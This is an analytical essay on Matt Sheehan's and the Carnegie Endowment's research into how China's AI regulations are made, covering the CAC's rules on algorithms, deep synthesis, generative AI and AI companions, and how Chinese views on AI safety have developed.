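# Matt Sheehan and the Carnegie Endowment on understanding and engaging Chinese AI governance

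## Sheehan's project and the Chinese rules it examines

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies how China develops and regulates artificial intelligence. According to his Carnegie biography page, *Matt Sheehan*, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, spending part of that time as the first China correspondent of the World Post, and later led research on Chinese technology at the think tank MacroPolo. He and Scott Singer, a Carnegie fellow who works on the governance of advanced AI, direct Carnegie's *China AI Initiative*, which publishes analysis of Chinese AI and brings American and Chinese experts together. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the views in these works are their authors' own.

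Two long papers form the core of Sheehan's work on regulation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he surveyed the rules China had issued by July 2023 and introduced a method he calls reverse engineering, in which he splits a finished regulation into its terms and provisions and traces each one to its source. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (February 2024), he applied the method to the first two binding regulations. In a shorter article, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024), he examined whether Chinese scientists and officials worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

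Sheehan planned a series of three papers on the regulations. In both of the first two, he promised a third on the debates behind China's rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. That third paper seems never to have appeared. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) covers those debates in a few paragraphs of a longer history, which runs from 2017 to the months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Singer and Sheehan do not present it as the end of the series. Sheehan has therefore closely traced the individual provisions of two of the three main regulations.

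Sheehan's later pieces cover newer Chinese policy. His website lists analyses of a Chinese framework on AI risks, a plan to spread AI through the economy, and draft rules on AI companions. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) then considered what the two governments might do about AI risk.

### The regulator and its three regulations

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which dates from 2014, is the country's main internet regulator. Its central task has always been controlling online content, but it has also taken on cybersecurity, data policy and other internet matters. It belongs to both the Chinese Communist Party and the government, an arrangement known in China as one organization with two nameplates. Sheehan uses the term "party-state" for the party and government together, which is useful for describing bodies like the CAC.

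The CAC wrote the first draft of each of the three regulations at the center of Sheehan's work. Other agencies joined it in issuing the final texts.

| Regulation | Draft | Final text | In force | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC and the authorities for industry and information technology, public security, and market regulation |
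| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC and the ministries for industry and information technology, and public security |
| Generative AI (interim measures) | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and five other bodies |

Each of the three Chinese regulations covers one group of AI applications, while the European Union's AI Act is a single law for nearly all uses of AI. The Chinese regulations overlap because regulators tend to issue a new rule to fill the gap when they find an existing one inadequate.

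The first covers algorithms that choose, rank or filter what people see online, as well as "dispatching" algorithms, such as those that assign orders to food delivery riders. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically agreeable content (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Under Article 11, platforms must have people step in so that front pages, pop-up windows and lists of popular searches show approved material. Article 17 lets users switch off personalized recommendations, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Article 20 requires companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect their pay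 and rest, and Article 21 bars unreasonable price discrimination based on a customer's habits. The August 2021 draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the CAC dropped those words from the final version.

"Deep synthesis" is a Chinese term for using AI to create or alter text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes. Worry about deepfakes, realistic fabrications of a person's face or voice, prompted the regulation, but it covers much more. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, again mix political demands with protections for the public. Providers must "adhere to the correct political direction", and nobody may use their services to make fake news or harm the nation's image. Providers must also put a conspicuous label on synthetic material that could mislead the public.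 A person whose face or voice someone wants to edit must be asked first, but the provider only has to remind the user to ask. Users must register under their real identity.

Five days after the CAC and its partners signed that regulation, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new rules already covered chatbots on paper, since their list of technologies includes question-and-answer dialogue, but regulators wrote them with deepfakes in mind. Labels are more useful on fake videos than on machine-written text, and the rules didn't cover offline uses of generative AI because they applied only to online services.

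In April 2023 the CAC published a draft on generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, identified its provisions on training data and accuracy as the novel ones. Providers would have had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the truth of whatever their systems generated. No developer of large language models could promise that, because the models learn from text scraped from millions of websites and sometimes make things up. The draft also required output to embody "Core Socialist Values" and forbade discrimination by race or sex. The interim measures that followed in July kept the political requirement and the ban on discrimination, but asked providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data rather than guarantee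 it.

### Two misreadings

Sheehan wrote the 2023 paper to counter two habits he saw in Western commentary. The first is dismissing the Chinese rules as meaningless on the grounds that Xi Jinping and the party can disregard them whenever they like. The second is citing the rules to support a position in an American debate. Sheehan's example is Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the U.S. Senate, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road" for AI. Schumer was arguing for American legislation, and the content of the Chinese rules hardly mattered to his case.

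Sheehan grants that both positions have some basis in reality, but he objects that people who hold them never examine the regulations themselves. In the 2024 paper, he argues that the second position is a reason to study the regulations, because if the United States means to compete with China over AI governance, it should know what it is competing against.

Sheehan gave several reasons why the content of the Chinese rules matters. Chinese companies build their products to comply with these rules, and the products keep the resulting features when they are sold abroad. He expected this to affect content controls on language models in Indonesia and safety features of self-driving cars in Europe. He also expected the rules to influence research, because companies that have to meet a technical requirement will fund work on how to meet it, and China publishes more AI research than any other country.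 Finally, he expected American and Chinese systems to interact directly in areas such as financial markets and international airspace, which gives each country reason to know what limits the other's systems operate under. He made these forecasts in 2023 and gave less evidence for them than his firm wording called for.

The remaining reason is that Sheehan thinks other governments can learn from China's regulatory tools while rejecting their purpose. A censor can use a disclosure requirement or a model audit, but so can a legislature that wants to oversee automated decisions. This is more plausible for some tools than for others. The algorithm registry, the CAC's filing system for influential algorithms, applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", so it covers algorithms that could sway or organize people, whether or not they could injure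 anyone. A democratic government that borrowed the registry would have to replace that test, which determines which companies the registry covers.

Later experience partly supports Sheehan against the claim that the rules have no practical effect. Singer and Sheehan report that the first two regulations pushed platforms to add a switch for turning recommendations off. They also judge many of the provisions too vague to enforce, such as the duty to transmit "positive energy". The penalties in the recommendation rules are uneven as well. A company that withholds the off switch faces a warning and an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), a small sum for a large platform. For breaches of the clauses on workers, pricing and mainstream values, the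 regulation sets no fine, and officials must rely on other applicable laws. Reading the text could therefore have helped someone predict which clauses would change a product, but they would also have needed to know how the CAC behaves.

### What the rules are for

Sheehan ranks the motives behind the regulations. The first is information control, the party-state's steering and censorship of what people in China can read, see and publish. He regards political and social stability as flowing from it. The second, which he thinks foreigners overlook, is to deal with the social, ethical and economic harms of AI. The academics, journalists and officials who shape the rules work under tight political limits, and some subjects are closed to them, but he finds them "genuinely grappling" with the same problems as their counterparts abroad. The third is to lead the world in AI, a goal that China's government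 set for 2030 in its 2017 national AI plan.

Sheehan ranks leadership in *regulating* AI last among China's goals, as a "nice-to-have". This contradicts the view that China is racing to write the world's rules. His main evidence is that China first regulated recommendation algorithms, which run social media feeds and shopping sites everywhere but hardly figured in the international debate on AI governance. A government looking for prestige in that debate would have picked something else. The regulation does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and its successor uses a term, "deep synthesis", that nobody outside China was using. Sheehan adds that Chinese policy advisers described going first as a burden. They had hoped to learn from the European Union's finished AI Act, but the Europeans were too slow.

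This is a good argument about 2021 and 2022, but it does not extend to the third regulation. By April 2023 chatbots were a worldwide topic, so a government that wanted prestige and one that wanted to control speech would both have chosen to regulate them. The argument also cannot settle what China wanted afterwards. In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for the rest of the world, which suggests that international standing had become more important in Chinese AI diplomacy, regardless of how much it mattered in the domestic rules.

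Sheehan's later work also makes the rest of the ranking less fixed. In the 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it for the sake of growth when they feel behind. The first two regulations came out of a confident period, when Chinese firms led the world market for facial recognition and the economy was rebounding from the first pandemic lockdowns. The softening of the generative AI draft came during an economic slump, after ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. Information control was still a condition of doing business in 2023, but the leadership was less willing to sacrifice growth for more of it.

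The first two motives are hard to separate in practice. Sheehan's more recent essay *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise over two years in Chinese fears that AI will put people out of work. Ordinary people, policy advisers and, as far as he can tell, senior officials share these fears. He adds that the party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety. Protecting workers is a social aim, and an anxious workforce threatens stability, so the same measure can serve both motives.

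The ranking's scope depends on which rules Sheehan counted. The 2023 paper covers national policy documents whose explicit and primary purpose is to govern AI or algorithms. It excludes the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which affects AI but is not about it, along with local rules on self-driving cars and plans mainly intended to promote the industry. The 2024 paper is narrower, covering only CAC regulations on generative AI and on algorithms that the public encounters online. Because the CAC oversees online content, its rules tend to focus on that content, and a study of them will find information control at the top. The sample was reasonable, since these were China's first major binding rules on AI, but the ranking describes the motives for regulating companies' online services. Sheehan expected the emphasis to shift as regulation moved into industry and security.

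These rules mostly do not cover state surveillance. Singer and Sheehan note that the Chinese government had widely deployed AI-powered surveillance by 2020, but the three regulations deal with what companies offer to users. In the 2024 paper, Sheehan writes that the rules give Chinese citizens "meaningful protection from Chinese companies" but no such protection from the party-state. He says many foreign observers see this as a contradiction that defeats a core purpose of regulating technology, while in China it is "simply the reality".

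## How a Chinese AI regulation is made, in Sheehan's account

Sheehan explains how Chinese AI rules are made with a four-layer model he calls the policy funnel. The top layer is real-world events and conditions. A new technology or a scandal creates a problem, and the state of the economy limits what regulators will sacrifice to solve it. The second layer is Xi Jinping's worldview and party ideology, which shape how officials understand the problem. The third is what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do. The bottom layer is the party and government bodies that turn some of those ideas into a regulation.

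Sheehan calls the layers porous because ideas move back and forth between them. A scandal may raise a new problem while officials are already drafting, and a ministry that joins late may add its own clause. The model is therefore more useful as a list of places where a provision might have originated than as a sequence of stages.

### Who writes the text

In 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was micromanaging AI policy, although many foreign observers assume that he makes every important decision himself. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI regulations. The regulations also lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs typical of his interventions, and many provisions could be traced to think tanks or academics. Xi had said in 2018 that China must keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan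 agrees that Xi micromanages some other subjects. For example, Xi gave feedback on the plan to crack down on private tutoring, and he decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, after Alibaba's founder criticized the government.

Sheehan concludes that Xi sets the direction and that nobody will adopt a rule that contradicts his stated wishes. Much of the evidence is an absence of traces, which is weak because outsiders rarely see Xi's private instructions. The known origins of particular clauses are stronger evidence.

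One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the drafting. The agency has limited expertise in the law and technology of AI, so the bureau consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, and may ask a few of them to write parts of it. The bureau sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes a draft for public comment, revises it, and sends it to the ministries again before issuing the final version.

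Comparing the published draft with the final text can show a ministry's influence. China's antitrust authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, signed only the final version of the recommendation rules, which contained a new ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair practices. Sheehan thinks the agency most likely requested the ban.

### Toutiao and the missing editor

Sheehan began tracing the origins of the recommendation rules with their title. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is unusual enough that he could search state media for its first appearances. Between 2014 and 2016, it and a close variant appeared about once every couple of months, usually in passing. Mentions rose in late 2016 and early 2017, and several of the new articles were attacks on Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok.

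In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao simply matched readers with what interested them. He said it shouldn't try to teach them values and didn't need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Its website ran three further attacks on consecutive days in September 2017.

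Regulators followed in December 2017, when the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later, the managers replaced the app's default feed with one that promoted the party's news. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. That month the broadcasting regulator also permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes, and Zhang apologized publicly.

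The authorities had ordinary complaints about Toutiao, such as deceptive medical advertisements. Sheehan argues that the deeper problem was that Toutiao let an algorithm choose the news. When a newspaper or website featured a story, the party could hold a person responsible for that choice.

The CAC took nearly five years to get from the editorial to a draft regulation. In 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a technical committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That December it issued broader content rules that told platforms to intervene manually in their lists of popular topics. A year later, the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of subjects for legislation. Article 11 of the final regulation, on human control of front pages, gave legal force to the newspaper's demand for an editor.

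### Delivery workers and Article 20

The protections for workers in Article 20 began instead with a magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publishing house, ran a long investigation titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 percent of China's food delivery market, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. After it went viral, Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto the customer.

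In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies told delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft followed in August and included the protections for workers. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted these provisions.

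This is his best-supported case, because the testimony of people involved matches the dates and the wording. But the outcry came at a favorable moment, when Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the wealth gap, and the government was already punishing large platforms. The advisers' account can't show whether the same article would have changed a regulation in another year.

While officials were writing these protections, police were detaining the leaders of delivery strikes. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and soon after, the authorities arrested a prominent labor organizer. Sheehan considers this combination part of the party-state's usual response to social problems: it arrests people who organize without permission and tries to remove the cause of the anger. Sociologists and journalists who described the riders' conditions could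 take part in the world of ideas, but riders who organized to change those conditions could not.

An engineering manager at one of the delivery companies told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan doesn't claim that riders were better off as a result. The issue was still under discussion in August 2026, when Zhang and Peng (2026), in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, reported on a draft traffic law that would forbid platforms from using algorithms to force their workers to break traffic rules or tacitly allow them to do so.

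### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television series. A face-swapping app called Zao caused a second wave of concern that August. By early 2020 regulators clearly meant to act, and Tencent had reason to worry. The company, best known for the app WeChat, also owns streaming services, a film studio and many online games, all of which could use AI-generated media.

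In a May 2020 report, researchers at Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general and gave useful technology a bad reputation. They proposed "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in education and health care. They urged governments not to rush, but acknowledged the risks of fraud and misinformation and accepted that some regulation might be necessary.

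Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in state media before this report. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term. Sheehan writes that how the term got into the draft "remains a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up once others were using it.

Tencent's success may also have brought more of its own business under regulation. Regulators had been concerned mostly with face-swapping, but the report grouped it with many other kinds of AI-generated media, and the regulation covers the whole group, including machine-written text. Sheehan acknowledges that officials may have planned a broad rule anyway.

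### The algorithm registry

Both regulations require companies to enter influential algorithms in the CAC's registry within ten business days of starting a service. The recommendation rules require only the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service, where the company uses it, and a self-assessment. Sheehan learned from screenshots in a user manual on the registry's website that the CAC also asks whether the input data includes biometric or identity information, and which datasets the company used for training. The CAC publishes only the basic facts and a short, nontechnical description, and keeps the rest private because of concerns over trade secrets. Companies file each algorithm separately, so some have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

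Sheehan found two possible sources for the idea of China's algorithm registry. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang then proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm, so that regulators could tell whether the company had tampered with results for money. Years later, during the CAC's consultations on the rules for recommendation algorithms, an expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. The public part of the Chinese registry looks much like that directory, although it lists companies' algorithms rather than the government's.

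CAC officials could have thought of an algorithm registry without help from Liu or New York. China has long kept registries of things as different as construction projects and published books, and the CAC had set one up for blockchains in 2019.

Such registries normally just give the government a record. In 2023 this one began to work more like a licensing system, although the new generative AI rules had not changed the filing procedure. Officials would not accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe and secure, and in October a standards body drafted tests for models to pass before registration. Someone who read only the regulations would have missed this change, which mattered more to developers than most of the written provisions.

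### What the method can establish

Reverse engineering a regulation works best when its terms are unusual. Sheehan could date "algorithmic recommendation" and "deep synthesis" because hardly anyone had used them before, but he could not date a common word such as "security" this way. Counting articles in state media shows when the party's outlets took an interest in a subject, but it is less reliable for dating official decisions because, as Sheehan notes, state media sometimes prepare the public for a policy and sometimes explain it afterward.

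Interviews can fill part of the gap, as they did for Article 20. But Sheehan does not name the advisers he spoke to, so readers cannot check their accounts, and an adviser may know only one stage of the drafting. Outsiders cannot see the rounds of consultation inside the government. They can compare the published draft with the final text to see that a clause changed, but they usually cannot tell who wanted the change.

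The method also starts from finished regulations, so it picks out ideas that succeeded. For every magazine article that led to a clause, officials may have ignored many others. Sheehan's cases show that journalists and companies can influence Chinese AI rules, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Control, growth and the softened draft

In their 2025 history for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan look at why the same system is strict in some years and lenient in others. They describe a cycle with four periods, in which the government tightens control in times of confidence and turns to growth in times of weakness.

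| Period | Conditions | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5 percent; leaders believe China is catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in Chinese AI; growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | First two AI regulations; punishment of large technology companies | CAC |
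| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT, U.S. chip controls, growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI; delay of a national AI law | CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | DeepSeek's success, but a weak economy | Wider use of AI, with some new controls | Not yet clear |

Their main example of a turn toward growth is the softening of the draft generative AI regulation. After the CAC published the draft, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for specific amendments. Technology companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. The July text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

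The funnel shows where the amendments came from, and the 2025 account helps explain why officials accepted them. Youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and American chip controls appeared to threaten the whole industry. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials also eased controls because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage to the party than a social media post that millions see. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

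The 2025 account refines the funnel. Economic conditions and China's standing in AI were already in the top layer, and Sheehan had named both in 2023 as influences on the generative AI rules. The 2025 account adds a claim about the direction in which they influence regulation. It also gives the leaders' confidence more weight than the 2023 paper did, which located most of the activity in public debate and the bureaucracy.

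The periods fit some of Sheehan's own evidence badly. The campaign against Toutiao peaked in 2018, midway through the supposedly permissive Go-Go Era. Regulators had banned one popular app and blocked downloads of another, yet Singer and Sheehan call the party's concerns about algorithms in those years "largely theoretical". The pattern is also hard to use for prediction now. In 2025 technological confidence was high and the economy was weak, a combination not seen in the earlier periods. Singer and Sheehan concluded that Beijing's moves had become harder to anticipate.

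### The AI law that has not come

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft national AI law. Sheehan wrote the next month that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision, but that there was no firm deadline. His model was internet regulation, where narrow rules had accumulated for years before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 brought them together.

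China put off the AI law, a delay Singer and Sheehan connect with the turn toward growth. In March 2026 the legislature's leaders were still promising only further research, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council had since put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year. China still had no national AI law in early November, when an official again promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Sheehan was right that the government wanted such a law but wrong about when a draft might come. The funnel identifies who will take part in a decision but doesn't predict when they will make it.

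The official who made the November promise works for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. In 2023, Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, but he expected the science and industry ministries to gain from this and did not single out the NDRC. Yet the NDRC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in Chinese government.

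### AI companions

The funnel can also be tested on a newer regulation that Sheehan did not use to build it. At the end of 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, trace the rules partly to a case in the United States, in which a Florida teenager killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the chatbot service Character.ai and his mother sued the company. China had no case with as much publicity, but people in Chinese policy circles often cited this one.

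In September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the risks in a national safety framework. ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* points out that the next item was the danger to the existing social order, including "views on childbirth". The rules could have been meant both to protect vulnerable users and to promote the party's ideas about family life.

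The draft required a human to take over a conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. It also required companies to get each user's consent before training models on that user's conversations, while existing standards only required them to offer an opt-out. Nearly all AI companies train on such data, so Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften this clause. The draft's loose definition allowed the CAC to apply the rules to every chatbot, but they doubted it would.

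They appear to have been right about the scope. The final rules, published in April 2026, cover services that provide "sustained emotional interaction", according to Jiang (2026) in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The draft's definition did not require the interaction to be sustained. The NDRC again came second, after the CAC, in the list of issuing agencies given by the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules took effect on 15 July.

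The companion rules also show how much rule-making now happens in technical standards. The CAC can write a general duty into a regulation and leave the definitions to TC260, its standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 called for proposals for an accompanying standard while the companion rules were still in draft. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, proposed three signs of an "emotional interaction": the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, what it recognizes affects its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". Under his proposal, the regulation would cover a conversation that shows two of the three.

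## What Chinese officials and scientists mean by AI safety

In 2023 Chinese officials began withholding registration from AI models until satisfied that they were safe and secure. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safe" and "secure", and it can have three meanings in discussions of AI.

In the CAC's regulations, *anquan* (safety or security) mostly means political content security, or keeping forbidden material away from the public. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis required companies to evaluate their algorithms for *anquan*. As Sheehan explains in his August 2024 article, the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's economic and social rights.

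*Anquan* can also mean the security of computer systems and the state. Party leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Based on the context, Sheehan thinks they were referring to national security and China's control over its own technology.

Frontier AI safety means preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, for example through help with weapons or loss of human control. It entered Chinese policy later. Sheehan's first official example is from September 2021, when a committee of experts advising the Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI. One included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan translates the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety/security" when the context doesn't make its meaning clear.

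### The evidence Sheehan had in 2024

Sheehan argued in the 2024 article that Chinese concern about catastrophic risks had grown quickly, first among elite scientists and then, less certainly, among policymakers. His evidence is much stronger for the scientists.

Sheehan begins with Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University. In 2021 Gao and his coauthors described how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human beings. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Researchers elsewhere had made the same argument for years, but it mattered more coming from Gao because he is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two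 dozen people.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist and has won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. In October 2023 he coauthored a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another coauthor, Xue Lan, had chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said more bluntly that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

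These statements leave little doubt that some of China's leading scientists took the risk seriously, but they did not all agree. At the same conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. China's leading AI companies had also published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts.

Sheehan links the scientists' views to the government through the role of academics in Chinese policymaking. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies and have more say than technology executives, who dominate the American debate. This makes it likely that officials heard the scientists' warnings, but it doesn't show that they believed them. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, the journalist Alex Colville (2024) asked Sheehan how well the top leaders understood AI, and he answered "we don't really know". Outsiders could only infer whether Yao's message was reaching those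 leaders.

China's international statements are harder to interpret. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the demand that AI remain under human control, giving that demand the top leadership's endorsement. A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. But the declaration required nothing new of its signatories, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut China out of international rule-making, so they had reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the risks. Sheehan acknowledges this and does not treat the signature as proof of concern.

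### The Third Plenum clause

Sheehan's most important evidence about the leadership is one clause from the party's Third Plenum in July 2024. The plenum, which sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the party's own English version. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan to regulate.

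Neither version identifies the dangers, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appears in the decision. It is in the part on national security risks, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. He concluded that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was confident that the party did not mean political content, because the decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section.

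The placement of the clause on AI is good evidence against the political reading, but weaker evidence that the party meant frontier AI safety. The words just before it call for a stronger cybersecurity system, so the clause could easily be about hacked or faulty systems.

Official commentaries on the decision did not resolve this. The party's explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention catastrophic risks. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* came closer to the Western idea, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Singer and colleagues later noted that the op-ed's author was a senior official in Jiangsu Province, which makes it less direct evidence of the central leadership's views.

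Sheehan wrote that it remained unclear which risks the party had in mind and what it would do about them. He added that its leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The word for security there is again *anquan*, so the same term can be used to argue for building AI faster.

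### A safety association and a risk framework

Sheehan suggested watching for new institutions, especially a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023 to test advanced models. A partial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris, with Yao and Xue among its leading figures.

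Singer and colleagues based their study on dozens of interviews and found that the association was a network of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself, which is the core work of the British and American institutes. The researchers thought many of the experts involved were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government had backed them mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, and one member organization mostly promotes industry.

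Several other members do test models, and their evaluations mix the meanings of *anquan*. These range from looking for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

Domestic policy became more specific in September 2025, when TC260, the CAC's standards committee, and China's computer emergency response center released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it with the first version, released a year earlier. The new framework covers nearly thirty risks and discusses unemployment much more than the first version did. It also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. It warns that criminals could use them to train "malicious models".

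The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes that developers exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data. To prevent a loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In a Chinese-language commentary, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes. Some remedies lack detail. For flaws that spread from open models to the products built on them, the framework recommends only that assessment "should be strengthened".

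The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to an American standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. Whether that happens depends partly on whether the framework is meant for people in China or for diplomacy. Some evidence points to diplomacy, since both versions came with official English translations and the first version's stated purpose was to implement Xi's global initiative.

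Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the second framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 published it during China's annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly, a better venue for diplomacy, met the following week. The first framework had also led within four months to a draft plan for technical standards, some of which were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

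This is a persuasive case that Chinese regulators use the framework. The case is weaker for catastrophic risks, because the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention covered labeling AI-generated content, a familiar subject for the CAC. The 2026 companion rules also turned part of the framework into a duty, but that part concerns emotional dependence. The passages on weapons and loss of control may take longer to become binding rules, or may never become binding.

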